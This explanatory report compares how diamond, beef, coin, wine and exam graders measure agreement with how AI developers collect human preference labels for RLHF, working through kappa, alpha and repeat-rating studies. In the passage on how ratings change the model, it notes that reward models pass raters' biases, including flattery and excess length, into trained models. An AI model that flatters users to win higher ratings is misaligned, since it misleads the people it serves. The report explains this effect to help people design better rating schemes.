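# Designing rating scales for human feedback to AI: what commercial grading industries learned

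## How grading works in industry and in AI training

Grading is the practice of sorting items into ordered classes of quality by a shared standard. Gem laboratories grade diamonds, government employees grade beef, and teachers grade exam scripts. Similarly, companies that develop AI models pay people to judge which of a model's responses is better, or how good a single response is, and then train the model to produce more of what those people preferred. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These people often disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own verdict on the same response a week earlier. Diamond and exam graders have the same problem, and their employers have worked on it for decades.

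In this report, a grader is someone who assigns grades in an industry such as diamonds, beef or exams, and a rater is someone who judges AI responses. A label is one recorded judgement by a rater. A preference label records which of two responses the rater thought was better, and sometimes by how much.

### Why anyone pays for a grade

Most buyers cannot judge the quality of what they are buying. Someone choosing an engagement ring will not see the trace of yellow that separates one colour grade from the next, and the seller has an incentive to overstate the grade. Before the 1950s, the diamond trade had no widely shared scale for colour. Dealers called the most colourless stones "River" or "Water" and pale yellow ones "Cape" (King, Geurts and colleagues, 2008, *Color Grading “D-to-Z” Diamonds at the GIA Laboratory*). Jewellers each kept a few comparison stones of their own, so different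 shops could grade the same diamond differently.

A grade from an outside party lets two people who don't trust each other agree on a price. It also turns small differences in quality into large differences in price. King and colleagues report that on 5 December 2008, asking prices for a one-carat round diamond with no internal flaws differed by about 32% between colour D, the best grade, and colour E, the next one down. Between G and H, for a slightly less clean stone, the difference was still about 16%. A beef carcass of the top grade, Prime, is worth on average hundreds of dollars more than an ungraded one, according to the then agriculture secretary Tom Vilsack in The Cattle Range's *USDA Launches Pilot Beef-Grading Program* (2024). When a grade affects the price this much, inconsistent grading costs people money and leads to complaints.

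### Five grading industries

The best-known diamond grader is the Gemological Institute of America (GIA), a non-profit that issued its first formal report in 1955. Its colour scale runs from D (colourless) to Z (light yellow). GIA started at D to avoid overlap with older schemes that used "A" and "AA". GIA's own staff grade the stones. According to GIA's *Analysis & Grading*, they enter their colour opinions without seeing earlier ones, and GIA collects opinions until enough agree. The client who submits the stone pays for the grading. GIA's *Natural D-to-Z Diamond Services* (2026) lists a fee of $119 for a full report on a stone just over one carat.

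Beef grading in the United States is a voluntary service of the Department of Agriculture (USDA), which sends its employees into packing plants and charges the packer. There are eight quality grades, from Prime, Choice and Select down to Canner. Tatum, an animal scientist at Colorado State University, says graders use the animal's maturity and its marbling, the fat inside the ribeye muscle, to predict how tender, juicy and flavourful the cooked meat will be. In fiscal year 2025 USDA graded 94% of the steers and heifers that US plants slaughtered commercially, and 86% of those offered for grading received Prime or Choice, according to USDA's *Quality Assessment Division*. Many plants now use cameras to estimate the grade. Certified plant employees may also apply the grade themselves with an approved instrument, while a USDA grader checks samples of their work, under a procedure from USDA (2026).

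Coin collectors send their coins to firms such as the Professional Coin Grading Service (PCGS), an American company. Its 1-to-70 scale goes back to William Sheldon, a coin scholar who proposed in 1948 that a coin graded 70 would be worth seventy times as much as one graded 1. PCGS says at least three or four graders see every coin, with the first two grading independently, a third breaking any tie, and another checking the result. It charges the owner $23 for a coin worth up to $300, rising to $300 plus 1% of the coin's value for one worth more than $100,000. The fee therefore depends on a value that the grade helps to set.

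Wine competitions award medals that usually stand for a band of points. At the Decanter World Wine Awards, run by a British wine magazine, bronze means 86 to 89 points out of 100, silver 90 to 94 and gold 95 or 96. The judges, who are wine professionals, taste alone, knowing the region, style and price bracket but not the producer. They then compare notes and agree on a medal (Decanter, *How the judging and medals work*). The producer pays £172 per wine to enter (Decanter, *DWWA 2027 dates*). Judges at the 2026 California State Fair competition gave medals to 1,403 of 1,516 wines, going by the counts in Rancho Cordova Independent's *California State Fair Uncorks 2026 Commercial Wine Competition Winners* (2026).

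About 72,000 people, nearly all of them current or retired teachers, mark school exams in England, according to Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory*. The main exams are GCSEs (taken at about 16) and A levels (at about 18). Exam boards recruit and pay the markers, who grade anonymous scripts using a mark scheme, a document that sets out what earns marks. The regulator, Ofqual, describes the process in *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026). The boards convert marks into grades (9 to 1 for GCSEs, A* to E for A levels) only after marking ends, and no grade has a quota. Schools pay the entry fees, which averaged £55.80 per GCSE and £132.97 per A level at the start of 2026, according to Ofqual's *Qualification price statistics report* (2026).

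In all five industries, whoever pays for the grading wants a high grade, which is one suspected cause of grades rising over the years.

### From a rater's screen to a trained model

AI developers need raters because nobody can write down a formula for a good response. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as the basic reason for collecting preference labels. It adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

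Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit because the carpet is worn. The rater sees that prompt and two responses, both from the model in training. Response A is a three-sentence answer that the landlord usually may not, because ordinary wear is the landlord's cost. Response B gives the same answer in five paragraphs and adds a draft letter to the landlord. The rater picks A, and the developer stores the prompt, both responses and the choice. As Lambert points out, the choice records which response was better even if both are wrong, so it doesn't establish that A is correct.

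A single label does very little, so the developer collects many thousands and uses them to train a second model, the reward model. This is usually a language model with its last layer changed, so that it outputs one number, a score, for any prompt and response. No rater ever supplies that number. The standard method instead assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends on the gap between their scores:

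P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. For each label, training pushes the score of the chosen response up and the score of the rejected one down, and the push is larger when the current scores made the rater's choice less probable. If the rater chooses A when A already leads by two points, the push has a strength of 0.12 out of a possible 1. If B leads by two points, the same choice produces a push of 0.88. The drawback for anyone buying labels is that a careless label that contradicts a clear pattern changes the reward model more than a careful label that fits it.

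The reward model then stands in for the rater. The developer gives the original model fresh prompts, scores its responses with the reward model, and adjusts the original model to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The reward model can score far more responses than any team of raters could read. (Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the preference labels.) As the original model changes, old labels become less useful because they describe responses it no longer gives, so developers collect new labels from raters. Lambert mentions 14 stages of label collection for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

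On many rater screens, the rater marks how much better the preferred response is. On a 5-point scale, the middle point is a tie. Early work at the AI company Anthropic used an 8-point scale, which has no middle point for a tie. The reward model in that work was trained only on which response the rater preferred, not on how strongly. On other screens, the rater scores each response from 1 to 5, and the developer can later make pairs by matching the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. A checklist, which AI developers often call a rubric, splits the judgement into criteria that the rater marks as met or not met. Some criteria are mechanical, such as a rule that every sentence of a poem must start with the letter g. Others, such as "answers the question the user actually had", need nearly as much judgement as the overall choice. Public chat products often collect only a thumbs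 up or down on one response.

One rater, looking at the two answers about the carpet, might leave these records:

| Format | What the rater does | Possible record |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Picks the better response | A |
| Choice with strength | Places the pair on a 5-point line from "A much better" to "B much better" | 2 (A better) |
| Score | Rates each response from 1 to 5 | A: 4, B: 4 |
| Checklist | Marks four criteria as met or not | A: 3 of 4, B: 4 of 4 |

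The records support different conclusions, but none of them is a mistake. The rater likes the short answer a little better, thinks both are good, and ticks an extra box for B because it offers the tenant a next step. So the choice of format partly determines what the reward model will learn, even when raters are careful.

### Buying labels in 2026

Developers mostly buy labels from specialist firms that recruit and manage the raters. The two sides first agree on written instructions, which are often long and cover many corner cases. In the typical contract that Lambert describes, the firm then delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, and a small contract costs around $500,000. The first weeks are spent largely on calibration, which means getting the raters to apply the same standard, and the developer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. By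 week four or five the labels should be visibly improving the model, but often they aren't. Developers have to book work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead, and some firms have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

Outsiders can see almost nothing of how AI developers collect human feedback. A diamond's owner can pay GIA to reassess a grade, but nobody outside the developer can have a label reassessed. As of 2026, Lambert writes, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them, and standard contracts often forbid publication. The share of feedback that comes from people is also not public for the latest models. Many newer teams skip human raters and use the judgements of another language model or a ready-made reward model. Others spend their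 budget for human work on writing prompts and on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

### Reliability and validity

Every grade and every label can be judged on its reliability and its validity. Reliability is how consistently an item gets the same result when it is graded again, whether by another person or by the same person on another day. Validity is how well a grade reflects the quality it is meant to measure.

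Ratings can easily be reliable without being correct. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two answers is more accurate and gives 1,000 pairs to two raters. Both are in a hurry and pick the longer answer every time, so they agree on all 1,000 pairs. A month later they rate the same pairs and make the same choices. Any measure of agreement will show perfect reliability. But if the longer answer is more accurate in only 550 of the pairs, the labels are right 55% of the time, slightly better than chance.

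Unreliable labels are easier to notice than labels that are consistent but wrong. Raters who tossed coins would disagree often, and their labels could not track accuracy or anything else. Validity therefore requires some reliability. Reliability is also much easier to check, because it takes only a second grading, while checking validity requires some independent knowledge of the right answer. This makes it tempting to measure reliability and assume validity.

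### Where the comparison breaks down

Three differences limit what AI developers can borrow from graders.

A diamond has a colour whether or not anyone grades it, and that colour can be measured. In 1941 two men at GIA, working separately, compared four stones with a wedge of tinted glass, taking thirty readings per stone. King and colleagues quote a letter in which one of them reports that they never differed by more than an eighth of a division. Helpfulness may not be a single property like colour. Of the two answers to the tenant's question about the carpet, the short one is quicker to use and the long one helps the tenant more, and no instrument could add those two merits together. Some of the commercial grading industries have the same problem. Decanter defines a gold medal as an "outstanding and memorable" wine within its category, which no instrument can measure. Wine and essay marking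 are probably more like AI feedback than diamond grading is, so a method shown to work only on diamonds deserves more suspicion.

Raters can also disagree without either of them being wrong. If one diamond grader enters E and another enters F, the laboratory can reasonably treat the difference as error and ask for more opinions. But a rater who prefers the three sentences and one who prefers the letter may simply want different things, as tenants do. Pressing them to agree would make the labels more reliable but lose information about what people want. Much disagreement is still ordinary error, as when a rater overlooks a false statement about the law, but a preference label alone doesn't distinguish error from a difference in what raters want.

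Grading a diamond doesn't change the diamond, but RLHF uses ratings to change the model itself. People may respond to commercial grading. PCGS traces its trade back to rampant counterfeiting and "coin doctoring", and USDA (2026) encourages ranchers to use carcass grades in breeding better cattle. But doctoring a coin takes a forger, and breeding a better herd takes generations of cattle. RLHF adjusts the model thousands of times towards whatever raises the score, and the reward model has learned the raters' weaknesses along with their good sense. Lambert names flattery and length among the biases that pass easily from preference labels to the final model. A diamond grader who slightly favours a certain look will misgrade some stones, while raters who slightly favour long answers can make the model too wordy for every user.

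## Measuring how well graders agree

Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, treats "consensus" (agreement between judges) and "reliability" (each judge's consistency with their own judgments) as separate requirements for expertise, though "reliability" usually covers both. He compares the levels found among wine judges with those in medicine, auditing and four other fields.

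Two raters may disagree because they have different preferences or because they make careless mistakes, and their agreement rate alone doesn't show which. Suppose both prefer short answers, but each picks the long one by mistake one time in five. They will agree on a pair if both choose the short answer (0.8 × 0.8) or both slip (0.2 × 0.2), which comes to 68% of pairs. If the first rater judged the same pairs again a week later, they would also match their own earlier choices only 68% of the time, so carelessness alone can explain the disagreement. If each rater instead repeated 95% of their own choices and they still agreed with each other on only 68% of pairs, their preferences would really differ, and more careful work would not remove the difference.

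A grading organisation can check whether a grader is consistent by using blind repeats, which are items it shows to the same grader again without saying so. It doesn't tell the grader because a grader who recognises an item may just repeat the grade they remember.

### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two graders give the same grade. It means little without a baseline for chance agreement, since two graders who chose between pairs of responses by tossing coins would still agree on about half of the pairs.

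Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what the graders would reach if each handed out grades at random, but in the same proportions as before. Kappa is 1 if they agree on everything, 0 if they do no better than chance, and negative if they do worse. (The two hurried raters who always pick the longer answer would also get a 1.)

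Suppose two raters grade the same 100 responses as either "top" or "lower" and agree on 88. If each rater gives the top grade to 90 responses, random grading in those proportions would produce two top grades for 81% of responses (0.9 × 0.9) and two lower grades for 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. If each rater instead gives the top grade to 50 responses, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76.

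| Top grades per rater | Both top | Raters differ | Both lower | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 84 | 12 | 4 | 88% | 82% | 0.33 |
| 50 | 44 | 12 | 44 | 88% | 50% | 0.76 |

The raters differ on 12 responses in both cases. The difference between 0.33 and 0.76 comes from the mix of responses, so neither figure shows whether the work was sloppy or good. In both cases, 12% of the labels would change if the other rater had done the job.

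Still, I would not throw the lower figure away.

In the first case, the second rater marked down only four of the ten responses that the first rater marked down. In the second case, the second rater marked down 44 of the first rater's 50. A developer who needs raters to catch bad responses has good evidence about the second pair of raters and very little about the first.

On a scale with more than two grades, plain kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as heavily as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. With linear weights, a disagreement of two grades counts twice as much as a disagreement of one, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the total weighted disagreement between the graders to the total expected by chance.

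### Two experts with a kappa below zero

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, ran into the problem of lopsided grades with real experts. They had a language model break Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and summarise each one. Two people with PhDs in tax law then scored the output from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Both of them scored the same 28 issues, and these are the results for five of the qualities:

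| Quality scored | Same score | Kappa (linear weights) | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality of the issue | 64.3% | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Legal language | 89.3% | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Completeness of the summary | 85.7% | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Form of the summary | 78.6% | −0.11 | 0.98 |
| Outcome | 100% | undefined | 1.00 |

The experts gave the same score for the form of the summary 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa is negative. They agreed less often on generality, but kappa is much higher for it.

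The average scores for form (4.86 and 4.93) are possible only if one expert gave four summaries a 4, the other gave a 4 to two different summaries, and both gave every other summary a 5. Random scoring in those proportions would produce 81% agreement, slightly more than the 79% they reached, so kappa was negative. If they had agreed on just one of those 4s, it would have been positive. With so few low scores, kappa depends almost entirely on a handful of summaries that both experts considered nearly perfect.

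Piccioli and colleagues therefore rely on Gwet's AC2, a coefficient that stays stable when most items get the same grade. It gives a fairer picture of how often the experts differed, but it can be high even when raters haven't judged the items. Both experts gave every outcome a 5, so AC2 is 1.00, and two people who ticked 5 each time without reading the outcomes would have got the same result. No statistic can make up for a sample with almost nothing bad in it, so a developer who wants to test whether raters recognise bad responses has to include enough of them.

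### More than two graders

Cohen's kappa is for two graders who both grade every item. Labelling projects often have dozens of raters, each of whom sees a small part of the material. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters and missing ratings. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled among the items. Like weighted kappa, alpha can give larger disagreements more weight. Lopsided grades distort it in much the same way as they distort kappa.

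For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. This is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items, with the rest coming from the graders and from chance:

intraclass correlation = variance between items / total variance

*The preferences and prejudices of Australian wine critics* gives an intraclass correlation of 0.426 for four critics who had all scored the same 258 wines, which means that less than half of the variation in scores was due to the wines. Only some versions of this statistic fall when one critic always scores three points below the others, so a figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which version they used.

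The paper on Australian critics also gives an "alpha reliability" of 0.748, which sounds far better. This figure is the reliability of the four critics' average score, not Krippendorff's alpha. The average is steadier than any one critic's score because some of the critics' errors cancel, so 0.748 would greatly overstate the reliability of a single critic.

### Three glasses from one bottle

Wine competitions have produced some of the best evidence on how well experts agree with themselves. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) analysed blind repeats from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four expert judges tasted 30 wines in one sitting, with three samples from the same bottle hidden among them. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year.

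About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine a bronze for one sample and a gold for another. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. Hodgson also used analysis of variance, which splits the variation in scores among its possible causes, and concluded that only about half of the panels had based their awards purely on the quality of the wine.

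The first of these results is less serious than it sounds, because a one-point difference can change the medal. On a scale like Decanter's, where silver starts at 90 points, a judge who scored the three samples 89, 90 and 90 would have awarded two different medals, although nobody could reasonably expect more precision than that. Giving identical wine both bronze and gold is much worse. Silver covers five points on that scale, so the judge's scores would have to differ by at least six.

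Medals from different competitions agree poorly too. Hodgson (2009), in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, looked at 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions. Of these, 47% won a gold medal somewhere, and 84% of those gold-medal wines got no award at all from another competition. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because every extra entry gives a wine another chance to win gold and another chance to get nothing. A wine with a 12% chance of gold at each of five competitions has a 47% chance of winning at least one. But that calculation assumes that results at different competitions are independent, and Hodgson found that a gold at one did not make a gold at another any more likely.

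Later studies reported more favorable results for wine judges. In *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017), Bodington examined four tastings in which judges unknowingly rated the same wine more than once, and found that their ratings of that wine were closer than chance would explain. About a third of judges came within one rank of perfect consistency, and two thirds within two ranks. He suggests treating a rating as one draw from a range of ratings the judge might have given, whereas most research treats it as fixed. In *Rate the Raters* (2021), he compared the ratings of 54 judges across 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly with those of their colleagues, but about 10% of judges gave ratings that he couldn't distinguish from random ones.

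These findings are compatible with Hodgson's because the two 10% figures describe different groups. Hodgson's 10% are the judges who were most consistent with themselves on a strict test, while Bodington's are those who did worst on a looser test of agreement with other people. Most wine judges seem to fall in between. They can taste a difference in quality, but a single score from one of them is too noisy to settle whether a wine deserves silver or gold.

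### How often an exam script gets the right grade

England's exam boards have much more data than the wine competitions. Senior examiners mark some answers first, and the mark they give is called the definitive mark. The boards then mix these answers into the work of ordinary examiners, who don't know which ones they are. The pre-marked answers typically make up about 5% of what an examiner marks. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used 16.4 million marking records from the summer of 2017, nearly all of them for pre-marked answers, to estimate how often students receive the grade that the definitive marks would have given them.

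No examiner marks all of one student's papers, so Rhead and colleagues had to calculate how likely marking errors were to change a student's grade. For each question, they took the average difference between examiners' marks and the definitive mark, and the spread of those differences. They added these up across all the questions in a qualification, assuming that errors on different questions are independent. Then they calculated how likely the combined error was to push a student over a grade boundary at every possible total mark, and averaged the result over the marks that students actually got.

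Suppose a grade runs from 60 to 70 marks and the typical marking error (one standard deviation) is 3 marks. A student who deserves 65 gets the right grade about 90% of the time, but a student who deserves 61 gets it only about 63% of the time. Across three such papers, the grade spans 30 marks, but the typical error grows only to 5.2 marks because generous and harsh errors partly cancel. A student in the middle of the grade then gets the right grade more than 99% of the time. This is why Rhead and colleagues found better results for whole qualifications than for single papers.

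For whole qualifications, the chance of getting the definitive grade ranged from 96% in one mathematics qualification to 52% in one English language and literature qualification. The chance of being within one grade of it was above 95% for every qualification.

Figures for single exam papers show the same pattern. According to Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers*, the chance of receiving the definitive grade was about 95% in French, 85% in physics and just over 50% in English literature. For individual questions, Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports that examiners gave exactly the definitive mark 95% of the time in physics and 50% in English.

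HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, a critical report from a British think tank on higher education, uses these numbers to calculate that about 81 of every 100 students taking A levels in mathematics, further mathematics and physics get three correct grades, compared with about 20 of every 100 taking English language, English literature and history. The arithmetic is reasonable, but "wrong" is too strong for some of these grades. As Rhead and colleagues point out, the boards record only one definitive mark per answer, even if a second mark would have been just as defensible, and counting the other defensible marks would raise all of the figures. Nobody knows by how much, because the boards don't record those marks.

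The gap between subjects also has two possible causes. Examiners may agree less about an essay than about an equation, or the exam may have produced marks so bunched together that the grade boundaries are close and small errors change the grade. Rhead and colleagues advise comparing only closely related subjects or exams with similar questions.

One comparison with other countries uses questions worth six marks. In the international research, exact agreement ranged from 46% to 75%, and agreement within one mark from 87% to 98%. English examiners agreed about as often, though exact agreement in geography was near the bottom of the range. Their results barely changed between 2013 and 2017.

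### Agreement between raters of AI responses

Anthropic's 2022 preference data is an early example of labels for RLHF. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science graduate students relabel 720 pairs of responses from this data, with two students per pair. The students had an hour of training, but the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. For each pair, students could choose response A, response B or neither.

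Two students made the same choice on 59% of pairs. On another 22% only one of them had no preference, and on the remaining 19% they chose opposite responses. Random choices would have matched on about 36% of pairs, given how often the students used each option. Weighted kappa was 0.40, which is well above chance but far from a shared standard.

The same students had also scored each response separately from 1 to 5 at a different time. If the higher-scored response is treated as the preferred one, a student's two verdicts on a pair matched 60% of the time, hardly more often than different students agreed with each other. The change of task probably explains some of this inconsistency, and a proper blind repeat would be better evidence, but the result suggests that differences in taste were not the main reason the students disagreed.

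Dsouza and Kovatchev also tried removing the pairs on which two students had differed most, about one in eight. Weighted kappa for the strength of preference rose from 0.43 to 0.72, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. That conclusion doesn't follow, because removing the worst disagreements raises agreement automatically, even if the disagreements were accidents. Only new raters could show whether the remaining pairs were easier to judge. Their own results give some reason to doubt it, since most of the pairs that caused large disagreements when students compared responses did not cause them when students scored responses separately.

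Raters are rarely asked to repeat a preference judgement, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling (2026)* includes a small set of repeats. Ordinary users compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history and said which they would rather receive. One answer drew on stored facts about the user and the other didn't. Three days later, ten of the users judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, though they may have known that the pairs were repeats. They preferred the same answer both times for 51 of the pairs (68%). The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

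These users were judging for themselves, so they could not have misunderstood somebody else's standard. Either their preferences were not very stable or they did not read carefully both times. With only 75 judgements from ten people, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the gap between "much" and "slightly" could be due to chance.

Because repeat ratings are scarce, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of rated conversations with AI models, the two ratings differed by 15 points or more in 20% of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, they differed by that much in 36% of 673 cases.

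The second figure is too high to use as an error rate. The PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that four of those pairs differ in meaning, so one prompt should get a higher rating. For the three pairs with the same meaning, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to one version of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor and 0 to the other. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe 44 cases of identical content, including a reply to "Hello" that one person rated 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They picked these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the cases don't show how common such swings are.

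The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases ratings in one direction rather than averaging out. Carelessness alone might explain this bias, since random ratings on a 100-point scale average about 50 and would lower the score of any clearly harmful prompt. Either way, collecting more labels from the same raters would not remove the bias.

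### Repeats and checks in the same study

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well raters agreed with each other and with themselves on the same material. The eight raters judged how similar two AI responses were rather than which was better, so the results provide little evidence about preference labels, but the design would work just as well for preferences.

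Three raters judged each of 90 pairs of responses on a 5-point scale, first for overall similarity and a day later for similarity of meaning and of form. In each round, every rater also saw three of their pairs again, at least a dozen items later and with the two responses in reverse order. Two further items were attention checks that paired a response with itself, which should get the top score.

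| Judgement | Same score on repeat | Repeats within one point | Different raters within one point | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78% | 0.37 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 82% | 0.33 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84% | 0.61 |

The raters gave the top score to 46 of the 48 identical pairs, so they were paying attention. When they scored a pair a second time, they matched their own earlier scores best on meaning, which is also where they agreed least with each other by Krippendorff's alpha. Each rater seems to have a fairly steady idea of what "similar in meaning" involves, but that idea seems to differ between raters. Clearer instructions might help, but telling the raters to concentrate would not. This is only a plausible reading, because there were just 24 repeats per row and raters may have remembered a pair from earlier in the session.

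Even expert raters can agree more on one task than on another. Two tax lawyers who worked with Piccioli and colleagues had written their guidelines together and practised on 20 other judgments. Their lists of the legal sources that mattered to an issue overlapped by 97% on a standard measure, while their lists of the issues themselves overlapped by 88%. One lawyer found 47 issues and the other found 37, all of which were among the 47, so the first lawyer consistently had a lower bar for what counted as an issue.

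### Which figures can be compared

The figures above don't show whether the students or the tax lawyers were better at telling good work from bad, because the two groups used the 5-point scale differently. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students came within one point of each other on 72% of responses. They used all five scores about equally often, and two people scoring at random in that way would come within one point 52% of the time. The lawyers came within one point of each other on 89% to 100% of issues, depending on which quality they were scoring. Almost all their scores were 4s and 5s, and two people who use only those scores can never be more than a point apart.

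Exam results and preference labels are not comparable either. Ofqual's figures measure how often examiners match an answer that senior examiners fixed in advance, whereas the figures for preference labels measure how often two ordinary raters match each other, which is harder. If two raters each pick the right one of two answers 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree only 68% of the time. The 52% for English also doesn't mean that examiners do worse than the students, whose figure was 59%, because an exam has many more possible grades than a choice between A, B and neither.

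The choice of items matters as much as the choice of statistic. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a language model to select the 15 pairs whose answers differed most from each user's 100 candidate pairs. Repeat judgements might well be less than 68% consistent on ordinary pairs, whose answers differ less.

The safest comparisons are within one study, with the same items and the same scale, such as Qiu and colleagues' comparison of repeat ratings by the same rater with ratings by different raters, or the comparison of English six-mark questions from one year to the next. A developer can make a similar comparison with an ordinary batch of labels by sending some pairs back to the same rater and some to a second rater. This requires more repeats than most of these studies had. Estimating a rate of about 68% to within five percentage points either way would take roughly 335 repeated pairs.

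## How many grades to use and how to define them

The same raters, judging just as carefully, will agree more often on some scales than on others. Much of the difference comes from the boundaries between grades. Quality usually varies smoothly, so two nearly identical items can get different grades if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

As with exam scripts, a response close to a boundary between grades is much more likely to get the wrong grade than one in the middle of a grade. In one GCSE mathematics qualification that Rhead and colleagues examined, students were practically certain to get the definitive grade unless their total was within a few marks of a boundary. A disagreement of one grade is therefore weak evidence that either rater was careless.

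### What narrower grades cost

Adding grades to a scale adds boundaries between them. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, and a rater's estimate of a response's quality is typically off by 5 points (one standard deviation). The table below keeps that error fixed and changes only the width of the grades. It assumes responses are spread evenly across the scale and leaves out the top and bottom grades, which raters get right slightly more often because each has only one neighbour.

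| Number of grades | Width in points | Rater gives the right grade | Two raters give the same grade | Typical error of the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 80% | 72% | 7.6 points |
| 10 | 10 | 61% | 49% | 5.8 points |
| 20 | 5 | 37% | 27% | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 1 | 8% | 6% | 5.0 points |

The last column is the typical distance between a response's true quality and the midpoint of its grade, such as 70 for a grade that covers 60 to 80. It combines the rater's error with the error from rounding:

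typical error = √(rater's error² + width² / 12)

Going from 5 grades to 10 cuts the typical error by about 25%. Going from 10 to 20 cuts it by another 10%, and from 20 to 100 by only 4%. The error can't fall below the rater's own 5 points, however fine the scale. Grades about twice as wide as the rater's error therefore capture most of what the rater can perceive.

Agreement falls from 72% at the top of the table to 6% at the bottom, although the raters are no worse at judging, so low agreement on a 100-point scale is no reason to retrain them. The harm comes from acting on small differences between scores. A response that scores 71 is truly better than one that scores 70 only about 56% of the time. With a gap of ten points, the higher-scoring response is truly better about 92% of the time. A developer who turns scores into preference labels should ignore the smallest gaps or give them less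 weight.

Like an exam board, a developer can store fine-grained scores and choose the width of the grades later, once blind repeat ratings have shown how large the raters' errors are. If several raters score each response, their average has a smaller error, so the grades can be narrower.

### How coins went from three top grades to eleven

Sheldon's original 1949 coin scale ran from 1 to 70 but used only 18 of those numbers. Only three of them, 60, 65 and 70, were for coins that had never circulated, which collectors call Mint State (MS). According to Coin World's *How the 'perfect' coin label has changed since 1986* (2016), rising prices in the late 1970s, particularly for silver dollars, created demand for more precise grades. Dealers invented their own, such as MS-65+++. Bowers recalls in *Grading undergoes multitude of changes* that nobody defined them.

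The American Numismatic Association (ANA), the collectors' society behind the official grading standards, recognised the grades 63 and 67 in 1981. Five years later, PCGS opened with all eleven whole-number grades from 60 to 70 because, according to the company, its founders felt that expert graders could define more than the usual four. The ANA's grading service, ANACS, did the same within six months. Grading firms have since divided these grades further with plus signs and stars, according to the Numismatic Bibliomania Society.

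Each new grade needs a definition that separates it from its neighbours. A common description of a 63 allows numerous small marks and a few heavy ones, while a 64 may have several small marks and one or two moderately heavy ones. Two careful graders could easily disagree about where "several" ends and "numerous" begins. The Los Angeles Times' *Irvine Service Determines Whether Coins Make the Grade as Investments* reports that an untrained eye sometimes can't tell a 63 from a 64, though the difference can be worth thousands of dollars. ANACS used example coins as well as written definitions. It waited to use the new grades until it had assembled coins that fitted them, and it had $45,000 to buy some, according to Morgan and Walker's *ANACS*.

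The extra grades probably reduced agreement, but critics were already attacking ANACS for inconsistency in 1982, when it recognised only five Mint State grades. In 1990 the Federal Trade Commission accused PCGS of falsely claiming that its grading was consistent and objective (*FTC Charges Coin Certification Co. Misrepresents Objectivity of its Coin Grading Services*). The settlement prohibited PCGS from making false claims about its consistency.

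Coin World magazine later sent the same 15 coins to eight grading firms. It published the results in May 2003, according to astrorat in *Help Needed*, and a collector copied out the grades in *Great Article in Coin World This Week*, a forum thread started by Endo. For a 1921 silver dollar, two firms gave 64, three gave 63, one gave 62 and two gave 61. If the firms had rounded down to Sheldon's three grades, all eight would have given 60. With the five grades of 1981, five would have given 63 and three 60. The finer scale created disagreement about this coin, but it also let buyers see that most firms thought it better than a 60.

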